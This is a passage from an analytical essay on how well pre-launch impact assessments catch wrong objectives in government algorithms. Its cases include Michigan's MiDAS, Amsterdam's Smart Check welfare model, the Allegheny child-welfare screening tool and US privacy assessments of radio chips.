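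Ofqual could reasonably answer that its target matched its instructions. Ministers had asked it to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years, so that a 2020 grade would mean roughly the same as a 2019 grade. The model did this better than the teachers' grades, which were clearly higher overall. The objection is partly to the goal, as it was with the health-care algorithm that predicted cost. But ministers also wanted grades to decide individual students' next steps, and no arrangement without exams could serve both aims well. Ofqual's tests could measure how well the model served the first aim. Deciding how much unfairness to individuals was acceptable was a political choice, and it was properly made only after the results were out.

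The conflict was visible in the formula, but Ofqual did not publish its full account of the model until 13 August, the day students received their grades. Outsiders therefore could not work through an example like the history class in time to make a difference.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan made an error much like Robodebt's, but earlier. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in late 2013. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) puts its cost at $47 million and reports that the state's technology department designed it to run without human intervention. By mid-2015, MiDAS had identified 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state then reviewed some of those cases and found that MiDAS had been wrong in 93 per cent of the ones it reviewed.

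*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, published by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency in May 2017, reports a lower reversal rate. The agency had checked 14,454 of another 28,000 cases, upheld 7,582 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. The two reviews seem to cover largely different cases. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* links the 93 per cent to the period without active human oversight and puts the number of people falsely accused at 20,000 or more. At that error rate, the first review must have covered at least 21,500 cases. Adding the 28,000 brings the total close to the 53,633.

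In 72 per cent of the reversals announced in 2017, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $3,900 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $300 in every week, including the seven in which they truthfully reported having no work. This averaging accounts for about 4,950 wrong findings, a third of all the cases reviewed by then. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

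MiDAS had a worse objective than Robodebt because it treated an apparent gap as fraud, not just as a debt, even though a gap can't show that anyone intended to deceive. Better wage data would have removed the false gaps, but people who had made honest mistakes could still have been found to have committed fraud.

Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also point to a fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. Michigan's figures don't show how many of the findings in the first review came from that fault and how many from averaging. Not every reversal proves that the person was honest. The agency reversed a finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers were slow to do so. Some of those people may have been working while claiming benefits, but the agency had no evidence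 of it and should not have made the findings.

The state's technology department described how MiDAS was meant to work, but the published reviews, all written after launch, don't establish what anyone tested beforehand. The Auditor General reported in February 2016, more than two years after the system started and six months after the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had stopped using it alone to decide fraud cases. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

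Testing one invented worker who lost a job halfway through a quarter would have revealed the averaging fault without a large back-test, just as changing pay dates revealed the problem with Universal Credit's income window. But the tester would have had to think of that case, since testing only people with steady jobs would have shown no problem.

### An aged-care tool that assessors could not overrule

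Since November 2025, Australia has used the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much support older people can receive. A human assessor collects information about the person, and the tool turns it into a funding classification. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, published in July 2026, reports that many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were then classified for less support. Assessors who disagreed with the tool could not override it.

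This pattern suggests that the classification doesn't track need, but doesn't prove it. The earlier classification may have been too high, or the new scale may measure something different. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to compare the tool's results with independent judgements of the same people's needs.

A simple check before launch could have caught the worst version of the fault. Testers could worsen one thing about an invented person, such as their ability to walk, and confirm that the funding never falls. The rules for the American caregiver programme that counted an amputated foot as no foot problem would have failed this check. It is unclear from iTnews' account, which covers the period after the department's tool became mandatory, whether the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing did anything similar. The federal government's AI impact assessment tool provides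 no evidence either way, since its guidance came out a month after the launch.

Outsiders often struggle to find such evidence in Australia. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a study of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and none had published a policy on how they did it.

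A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions. An error rate can't be calculated from this figure without the total number of decisions and the outcome of each review. Many older people who are unhappy with a decision may also never ask for a review.

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office confirmed that it was investigating complaints about the tool. Senators from several parties later passed a bill to make such tools support the assessor's judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed it as of July. An override would help people whose needs the tool obviously misses. By removing it, the department also lost a record of when and why assessors disagreed with the tool, which could have helped it find where the tool's classifications don't match people's needs.

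### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal resembles these cases but had a different main cause. For years, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded a full year's benefit back because of a small error, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. It also used a risk model to choose which applications staff should check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

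One way to weigh the causes is to imagine correcting each separately. Without the nationality input, staff would have spread their checks more fairly, but the parents they checked would have faced the same demands. A model that predicted proven fraud instead of incorrect applications would probably have sent fewer honest parents for checking, but it would not have helped parents who came under suspicion in other ways, such as through an investigation of their childcare agency. If the authority had asked parents to repay only what they had wrongly received, most of the ruinous debts would have been small, even with the same model.

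The harm was therefore severe mainly because of the law and how officials interpreted it. The nationality input made the harm more unequal, and the target was a lesser cause of harm. An impact assessment of the model alone could have caught the nationality input and perhaps the target, but it would have missed the repayment rule, which applied after the software had run.

Checking a decision rule against the law can also miss a wrong objective. That check exposed the flaw in Robodebt, because averaging income conflicted with the fortnightly rule. But in the Netherlands, the highest administrative court accepted the demand for full repayment until October 2019, so a lawyer who traced the rule to its source before then would have found support for it. To catch the error, somebody would have had to ask whether the rule served the benefit's purpose of helping parents afford childcare.

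### Cases chosen because they failed

Robodebt, the exam grades and MiDAS are well documented because they went wrong in public. Nobody holds an inquiry into a mistaken warning about a sound system, so the documented cases may make warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose a government launches 100 systems, ten of which have a seriously wrong objective, and officials warn about all ten. Investigators who read only those ten files will conclude that every warning was right. But if officials also write similar warnings about 45 of the 90 sound systems, only 10 of the 55 warnings, or 18 per cent, are about a system with a seriously wrong objective.

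Knowing how Robodebt ended also makes it easy to pick out DSS's advice of November 2014 as the important document. At the time, DHS officials also had an internal summary claiming that the law allowed averaging, colleagues who trusted appeals to correct mistakes, and years of experience using averaging in some cases. These were poor reasons to think the scheme was sound, but they help explain how people who had not read the advice could believe it was.

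This problem affects some cases more than others. DSS's officials wrote their objections before anyone could know the outcome, and they predicted specific consequences that later occurred. The claim that somebody could have spotted the fault in the exam formula or the Michigan rule is weaker, because it rests on examples built by people who already knew where to look.

A fairer test would give reviewers the pre-launch documents for a random sample of systems without telling them how the systems turned out. The sample would have to include projects that officials halted in time, because leaving those out would make warnings look less effective than they are.

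## Systems changed or stopped before full launch

Projects that officials halt before full launch rarely get a public inquiry, so their records usually stay unpublished. Amsterdam published more of its records than most. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine, and in November 2023 it stopped the project after a live pilot. By then the city had carried out more checks than most governments have tried on one system: a FRAIA, tests on past applications, outside reviews and meetings with benefit recipients.

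### What Smart Check predicted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to an investigator, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city policy adviser. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that the city wanted its Smart Check algorithm to take over the caseworker's initial screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

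The model scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

Amsterdam's welfare fraud model scored applicants on "investigation worthiness", according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It referred any applicant who scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The city admitted that its labelling of past cases was open to subjective interpretation, so the model was partly learning which cases earlier investigators had thought worth investigating.

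Whether that target was right depends on the goal, and the city had several. In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, Amsterdam says it wanted to stop people receiving money they weren't entitled to and falling into debt, to spare others a needless investigation, and to keep welfare affordable. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. In internal documents, the city called for fewer investigations, with a higher share ending in rejection.

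People have to repay benefit they weren't entitled to even if they made an honest mistake, so a label that covers honest mistakes suits the aim of preventing debt better than the aim of stopping fraud. But the label doesn't record how much debt each error would have caused. An applicant who forgot a document and one with large undeclared savings could both count as worth investigating. Rejections are a different measure, because an investigator may prevent a debt by getting a form corrected, without rejecting anybody.

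City staff projected in one document that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. But in the pilot, the city judged the model on whether it was free of bias and whether it was better than caseworkers at picking applications, and neither criterion required measuring its effect on debt.

### Approval from experts, objections from claimants

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Algorithm Register entry also lists a data protection assessment, the FRAIA, an AI impact assessment and an ethics guide. According to the entry, these established how far the city could reduce the risks and which would remain. The entry links to the data protection assessment but not to the FRAIA, so readers can't tell from it whether the group compared "investigation worthiness"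 with the aim of preventing debt.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others that advises the city on welfare, was harder to convince. Staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but after two more meetings the council still wanted the project to end. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

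The 3 per cent figure was a weaker argument than it looked. It covered only fraud, while the model was meant to flag errors of every kind, which must be more common. Caseworkers also read every application already, so they would have checked honest applicants even without the model. But the council was right to ask how many people the city was prepared to profile for each problem it found, and nobody could answer without saying which problems mattered.

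Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have accepted the idea because its members were too emotional about the benefit system. On Open Research Amsterdam, a site where it shares its research, the city presents Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and credits the council with "valuable input" on the system's design and use. The short description doesn't mention that the council asked the city to stop.

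### The bias test and the repair

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications it had received over the previous year or so. Investigators re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women.

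How unfair the model looked depended on the question. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

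Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but every measure except the first depends on investigators' judgement. If investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the true gap would have been larger than the measured one.

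The city made the same calculation for its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before launching a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, Amsterdam's data team reweighted the training files, giving more weight to files labelled worth investigating when they belonged to Western nationals and less when they belonged to others. Suppose the files cover 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them labelled that way. The team could give the 40 labelled Western files a weight of 1.25 and the other 60 a weight of 0.83, then give the 60 labelled non-Western files a weight of 0.83 and the other 40 a weight of 1.25. Labelled files would then make up 50 per cent of each group's total weight, and nationality would no longer predict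 the label.

As the city wanted, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants became about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But if an investigator had marked an application as suspicious for a poor reason, it stayed marked as suspicious.

It also had side effects, including a wider gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials in a letter that the model might now be fair to migrants as a whole but still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

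### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but it mostly increased them, and investigators were hardly any more likely to find a problem than when caseworkers chose the files. The disparities also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, and women 22 per cent more often than men.

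Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off score was too low. More than half of the training files were labelled "worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice, so ordinary applicants were likely to score too high. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off, but it would have had more trouble explaining the reversed disparities.

Some of the reversal may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large would appear about 15 per cent of the time even if the model treated everyone alike. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the numbers would be 195 and 160, and such a gap would appear by chance only 3 or 4 per cent of the time. In either case, the pilot was too small to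 show that the reweighted model was fair. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

Accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old procedure, which left the city with no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers relies on caseworkers' earlier results, and a change in the mix of applicants could have affected it. The rise in investigations is harder to dismiss, because reducing them was the main promise.

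De Koning and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, decided against it and told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions mounting political pressure, and dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

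The city went back to its caseworkers, though its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias in the human process but has postponed it several times.

### Which check found which fault

| Check | Fault found | Whether it questioned the target |
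|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer, data commission and Deloitte | None serious enough to withhold approval | No known objection |
| Participation Council | Too much intrusion for the amount of fraud | It opposed the whole project, whatever the target |
| Test on past applications | More wrong flags for men and people with non-Western nationalities | No; the target determined which flags counted as wrong |
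| De Zwart's letter | Possible unfairness to smaller groups | It criticised the premise of the project |
| Live pilot | More investigations, little gain in accuracy, reversed disparities | No, for the same reason as the earlier test |
| Journalists' re-analysis, after the pilot | More wrong flags for parents | It noted that the labelling was subjective |

De Zwart came closest to objecting to the system's goal. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Even a model that perfectly identified incorrect applications would do nothing for those people. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council and other advocates made a related complaint, that the city was neglecting the cost of living and the burden of reporting every change in one's circumstances.

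The city knew that its label was subjective, and it could easily have measured how subjective. Two investigators could have independently labelled the same 200 old files. If they had disagreed about 60, a model could have matched an investigator's labels on at most 170 files, averaged across the two, because it can agree with only one of them on each disputed file. Staff could also have calculated how much overpayment each of those investigations prevented, and checked whether the files marked "worthy" were the ones that would have led to debt.

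The city's audit office recommended a broader test, of whether an algorithm is feasible in the first place. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) is the city's reply to the audit, dated 10 October, after the Smart Check pilot and before the announcement that it was over. The auditors had examined the city's rules for algorithms and three algorithms, which the reply doesn't name, and judged that the rules paid enough attention to 49 of 61 relevant risks. The city agreed to add the feasibility test, to send high-risk algorithms to its executive board for approval, and to discuss with the elected council how much certainty about bias to demand. Council members had heard about the Smart Check pilot only in the month it was due to start.

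The live pilot of Smart Check succeeded in that the city found that the model didn't work and stopped before using it on everyone. But the pilot did not detect a misaligned objective. If it had shown equal error rates and fewer investigations, the city would probably have launched the model without knowing how well "investigation worthiness" tracked debt.

### Rare harms and common substitutes in child protection

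By 2017, Los Angeles County had dropped a predictive model on the basis of a back-test alone. The software company SAS had built the tool, known as AURA, to identify, from reports of suspected abuse, the children most likely to suffer severe harm. When the county tested it on past cases, about 95 per cent of the children it flagged had not suffered such harm.

AURA's target was close to the goal, since preventing severe harm to children is a large part of a child-protection agency's job. But such harm is rare, so most of a model's flags can be wrong. Suppose 200 of 100,000 reported children will be severely harmed, and a model finds 160 of them while wrongly flagging only 4 per cent of the others. Of the 4,152 children it flags, 3,992, or 96 per cent, will be flagged wrongly. Developers can get better accuracy figures by predicting something more common, such as a further report or a move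 into foster care, and a county that reads only those figures will prefer such a model even though its target is further from the goal.

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development had a model that used administrative records to estimate which young children would have a confirmed finding of maltreatment by the age of five. In 2015 officials planned to score newborns and wait to see which predictions came true. The minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study and wrote that the children were not "lab-rats".

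She objected that officials would identify babies at high risk and then watch without intervening. The target had a separate problem, which her objection didn't address. A confirmed finding requires somebody to report a family and a social worker to uphold the report, so families who see officials often are more likely to have one. The study would have needed a separate measure of harm, such as hospital treatment for injuries, to expose this problem.

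Rhema Vaithianathan, the economist who had led the New Zealand research, also led the team that built the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania. This was the child-welfare model trained partly on public-service records. The tool scores families when somebody calls the county's hotline. Its first version predicted whether, over the next two years, a child would enter foster care if the county investigated the call, and whether somebody would report the child again if it didn't.

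Allegheny County commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill before launching the tool in August 2016. They concluded that using it would be ethically appropriate if the county followed their recommendations, and that it might be wrong not to use the most accurate measure of risk available. The targets were not secret, and the county launched the tool with them.

Critics later rejected the same targets. Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that both outcomes record what neighbours and officials do rather than what happens to a child. A neighbour can call twice out of spite, and the agency itself decides whether to place a child in foster care. In late 2018 the county introduced a new version that no longer predicted repeat reports. The timing is consistent with a response to her criticism, but the county could have had technical reasons for the change.

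Some evidence supports the remaining target. A 2020 study by Vaithianathan and colleagues found that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with injuries, an outcome that the county's social workers don't control. Jacobs and Wallach recommend this kind of validity test, and the county might have run it before launch if it could have obtained the hospital records. The test isn't fully independent, because hospital staff report suspected abuse and so contribute to the records behind the scores. It also doesn't show that the tool sends investigators to the right families, since a child can be at risk of injury for reasons that an investigation won't change.

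Marissa Gerchick and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, turned to the decisions around the prediction. They argue that choices the developers presented as technical were really policy. One example is that the tool labels a household by the highest score of any child in it. If each child had a separate 10 per cent chance of a high score, the chance for a one-child household would be 10 per cent, and for a household with four children it would be

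1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 per cent.

Siblings have much in common, so the real difference would be smaller, but larger families would still tend to look riskier. The county could reply that one child in danger is enough reason to visit the home. An assessor who examined only the predicted outcome would have missed this issue, because the rule applies after the model produces its scores.

Reviewers accepted the Allegheny tool with its targets openly stated, while critics wanted a more direct measure of harm. The dispute was therefore partly over whose goal counts, not over whether anyone could see the target before launch. A later version dropped the weaker target, which is arguably the best outcome in any of these child-protection cases, but it came two years after the county started using the tool.

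### Why governments cancel systems

In *Automating Public Services*, Joanna Redden and colleagues (2022) studied why public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled 61 automated systems. Recurring reasons included doubts about effectiveness, criticism from civil society, press investigations and legal action, and several often applied at once. *The Fall of an Algorithm*, the source of the Chilean case, analysed 40 abandoned systems, including some from companies. It describes a common pattern in which people discover a system, work out what is wrong with it, publicise the problem and press the owner until it decides what to do.

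Neither survey can establish how often an impact assessment caused a cancellation, because most cancellations have more than one cause and the answer depends on how researchers count them. Smart Check's cancellation, for example, could be attributed to the pilot, a finding of bias, doubts about effectiveness or political pressure. The FRAIA is not on that list, although the discussion may have encouraged staff to measure bias.

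Courts stop systems for different reasons than assessors do. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch national system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. The ruling was one of the first anywhere to stop a digital welfare system on human-rights grounds. The law could have failed that test even if SyRI had predicted exactly the right thing, and a system with the wrong target could pass it if the law protected privacy well enough.

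Cancellation can also be partial. In the private sector, Amazon trained a hiring tool on its past recruits, most of whom were men. *AI Debris* (2026) describes how the model learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The company gave up the project when it could not reliably correct the bias, but a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. Researchers who record such a system simply as "cancelled" will miss the part that survived. Cancellation can also be followed by a new attempt, as in Los Angeles County, which began piloting a different risk model a few years after dropping AURA.

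A pilot and politics stopped Smart Check, a back-test stopped AURA, a minister stopped the New Zealand study and a court stopped SyRI. Rotterdam said that internal assessments of bias led it to suspend its fraud model. There is no record in any of these cases of an assessor comparing the target with the goal and ending the project because they differed. But these are a handful of cases that happened to become public, and projects ended for that reason are the least likely to leave a record.

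### Early stops leave few records

A team that drops an idea after one meeting has no system to register, no contract to publish and nobody to complain. Officials also have little reason to announce that they nearly built the wrong thing. By contrast, when a newspaper report or court ruling stops a running system, the cancellation is public from the start.

Suppose governments begin 100 projects with a wrong objective. Assessors stop 40 before launch, and the other 60 go live. Journalists and courts later stop 30 of those. If all 30 late cancellations become public but only four of the early ones do, a survey will find 34 cancelled systems, of which assessors stopped four, or 12 per cent. The true share is 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent. The survey would produce the same figure if assessors had stopped only four projects and all four had become public, so it can't show how often assessments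 work.

The bias can also run the other way, because a department that cancels a project for lack of money may prefer to say that it acted on its ethics review.

Even Amsterdam's records are misleading in places. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but gives no reason. The entry still includes present-tense claims that the model judges applications better than staff and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Those claims came from tests before the pilot, and the pilot's results contradicted them. A researcher who used only the register would conclude that the city had abandoned a fair and effective model.

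Governments could fix much of this by recording projects when officials first ask for money or staff and, if a project ends, briefly noting its goal, its target, the date, and the finding that led officials to end it. Researchers could then follow every project from the start instead of searching for the ones that caused a scandal. Amsterdam's entry would need only one more sentence, saying that the pilot had led to more investigations and that the city could not rule out discrimination.

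## What environmental, privacy and health assessments have achieved

Governments have kept too few records of algorithmic assessments to show how often they work. The older assessments they developed from have a longer history, and researchers have reviewed hundreds of environmental and health assessments to find out whether the forecasts came true and whether anybody changed a decision because of them. An assessor of government software needs both to predict what the system will do and to persuade someone to act on that prediction.

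### Environmental forecasts and what happened afterwards

Researchers can check a forecast in an environmental impact statement only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong and someone has measured the outcome after the project was finished.

In a study published in 1987, researchers checked 239 forecasts from a representative cross-section of 29 US environmental impact statements. Only 30 per cent of the forecasts were clearly close to what happened. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. For example, a forecast that noise "may increase at times" is harder to disprove than one that noise at the nearest house will stay below 55 decibels. Relatively few forecasts were plainly inaccurate, and the researchers found even fewer effects that nobody had anticipated.

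A British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), separates vagueness from error more clearly. The auditors could test 488 (56 per cent) of 865 predictions from 28 projects. The main reasons they couldn't test the rest were missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and dependence on timing. They found 383 predictions accurate or nearly accurate, which is almost four in five of those tested but only 44 per cent of all those a planning officer would have read.

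Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, examined only important numerical predictions that he could test. Their average accuracy was 44 per cent, with a standard error of five points. This figure measures how close the predictions came, not the share that were right, so its match with the British figure is a coincidence. Accuracy averaged 33 per cent when the effect was worse than predicted and 53 per cent when it was as predicted or milder. Assessors may have had reasons to play down harm, but part of this gap arises because the second group includes every prediction that came exactly true.

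The British audit also covered only projects that had received planning permission. Nobody could check a forecast that was alarming enough to stop a project, which is another case of selective labels. Even for completed projects, measurements are often missing. *Environmental impact assessment* (1991) reports that scientists usually had to predict effects on aquatic life without testing the predictions afterwards. According to *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by EIANZ, a professional body in Australia and New Zealand, assessors also tend to leave out how uncertain they are, partly to appear confident and avoid challenge.

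A precise and accurate forecast can still be about the wrong thing. *Towards increasing the utility of follow up in Canadian EA* argues that Canada's rules for checking on completed projects put too much emphasis on "what was expected" and not enough on "what was wanted". Suppose the invented benefit office forecasts that 70 per cent of its model's flags will turn up an error, and 70 per cent do. An auditor who checked only the forecast would give the office full marks, even though the model finds less fraud than the caseworkers do.

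The promised benefits of a project get even less scrutiny than its side effects. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), who studied three coal mines in endangered caribou habitat in British Columbia, point out that predicted economic benefits influence whether a project goes ahead, because decision-makers often reason that they outweigh the harm. But officials rarely check whether the benefits arrive. The equivalent benefit of a fraud model is the fraud it prevents, and checking this would reveal a wrong target.

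### Why two reviews of health assessments disagree

Accurate forecasts do little good if decision-makers ignore them. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) reviewed studies of the outcomes of environmental assessment and concluded that it plays a limited role in approving and designing projects. The paper attributes this mainly to the assessment's passive connection to the decisions it is supposed to inform.

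The evidence on health impact assessments, which estimate how a plan or policy will affect people's health, looks contradictory. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* cites one review of 135 assessments that found little evidence of influence on plans, and a study of 47 in Australia and New Zealand that found 65 per cent directly led to changes.

*The effectiveness of health appraisal processes currently in addressing health and wellbeing* (Gray, Carmichael and colleagues, 2011) covered 135 cases, but that number is misleading because only 22 were health impact assessments. Most of the others were broader environmental appraisals that included health, and 100 of these were Danish reports from a single study. That study recorded which health issues the reports discussed, but not whether anyone changed a plan as a result, so those 100 cases could not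 show whether the reports had any influence.

Recommendations from 11 of the 22 health impact assessments entered the plan, three of the 11 in the UK and eight of the 11 elsewhere. So did recommendations from one of the other appraisals, a transport study in Hong Kong. These 12 cases are 9 per cent of the 135, but 34 per cent of the 35 that are left after excluding the Danish reports. For health impact assessments alone, the share is 50 per cent, which is not far from 65 per cent.

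The higher figure comes from a survey of the people who had carried out 55 assessments. *The effectiveness of health impact assessment in influencing decision-making* (Haigh, Baum and colleagues, 2013) received responses covering 48 of them and classed 31 as directly effective. If none of the other seven was directly effective, the share would be 56 per cent.

| | Gray and colleagues | Haigh and colleagues |
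|---|---|---|
| Health impact assessments | 22, among 135 cases | 48 |
| Who reported the effect | Published evaluations, many by people who had done the appraisal | People who had done the assessment, with wider interviews for 11 case studies |
| What they looked for | Recommendations in the plan, then action on them, then better health | Any direct influence on the proposal, even a minor change |
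| Result | 11 reached the plan; almost no evidence about later steps | 31 directly effective |

Haigh and colleagues counted an assessment as directly effective if decision-makers accepted and carried out one recommendation, even if they ignored all the others. Ten respondents thought the same changes would have happened without the assessment, and none reported that it had led anyone to revoke or postpone a decision. The researchers acknowledge that unsuccessful assessments are less likely to be finished or reported, which biased their sample towards "the winners".

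The Scottish Government review describes a World Health Organization survey of 64 practitioners, more of whom considered health impact assessment ineffective than effective, although the survey did not clearly define "effective". Dannenberg (2016), in *Effectiveness of Health Impact Assessments*, combined five large evaluations covering about 200 assessments and concluded that the assessments had directly influenced some decisions. The evidence suggests that perhaps half of the health assessments that researchers could trace led to some change in a plan. Evidence on whether they made people healthier is still lacking, according to Blank, Hock and colleagues in *Evidence for the effectiveness of health impact assessment in spatial planning*.

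That rate is probably too optimistic for wrong objectives, because correcting one requires a much larger change. Suppose an assessor tells the benefit office to train its model on proven fraud and to print a telephone number on its letters. If the office adds the number but keeps the model, the assessment still counts as directly effective under Haigh and colleagues' definition. Cancellation is rarer than small changes. The Scottish Government review summarises a European study of 17 health assessments in which all but one had some effect, but none led anyone to cancel a plan.

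### Two departments under the same privacy law

Since 2003, American federal agencies have had to assess the privacy risks of new information systems that hold personal data. The White House's guidance tells them to identify threats, discuss alternatives and explain the final design. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares how two departments assessed privacy risks when both adopted chips that scanners can identify by radio from a distance.

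The State Department wanted to put radio chips in passports. Its published assessment was a page and a half long and didn't mention the radio technology or its risks. Officials had discussed "skimming", in which a stranger secretly reads the chip, as early as January 2003, but didn't request tests until February 2005, several months after completing the assessment. After public criticism, the department added shielding to the cover, a code to lock the data, and encryption. The launch slipped by a year, and officials never considered whether a radio chip was the right technology.

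The Department of Homeland Security considered radio tags for US-VISIT, a programme that records foreign visitors entering and leaving the country. Its two privacy assessments for the programme, of eight and 33 pages, described the system's design, the threats and how the department would reduce them. Its privacy office met privacy and immigration groups, and some of their concerns led to changes in the design. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2008) told the Senate that Homeland Security's assessments ran to 25 to 35 pages, while most of the State Department's were one or two.

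Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference to three conditions at Homeland Security:

- The chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, was a respected specialist who reported directly to the secretary and prevented the department and the White House from editing her office's assessments. The State Department's senior privacy official had a much wider job.
- She hired lawyers, technologists and other specialists, and placed privacy staff inside operating units. US-VISIT had its own privacy officer.
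- The department set up a committee of outside experts in privacy and security, and officials had to explain their projects to it.

The committee can't explain the quality of the two assessments, because both date from 2004 and the department announced the committee's first members in February 2005. The committee could have affected what later happened to the radio tags. Homeland Security was also a new department, so its privacy office had no settled habits to overcome. Two cases are too few to separate these influences. The conditions were also fragile. After Kelly left, her post was empty for ten months, and a new secretary moved authority over privacy policy to a central office.

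Counting completed assessments would have ranked the two departments the other way round. In 2006, Homeland Security lacked a complete or current assessment for 76 per cent of the systems that needed one, while the State Department claimed to have assessments for 151 per cent of its systems, which is impossible. The careful work on US-VISIT was an exception within Homeland Security.

### The tag on the departure form

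US-VISIT is also the closest case in these older records to officials dropping a wrong target before full launch. The law required Homeland Security to collect biometric data, such as fingerprints, from visitors as they left. For land borders, the department proposed putting a radio tag in the paper form that visitors carried. Reading the tag would show that the form had left the country but not who was carrying it, so the department would have been using the form's departure as a proxy for the person's.

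The department tested the tags at five border crossings and had trouble reading them. In January 2007 GAO reported a more basic problem, that the technology could not ensure that the visitors who entered were the ones who left. The following month the secretary, Michael Chertoff, announced that he was abandoning the scheme.

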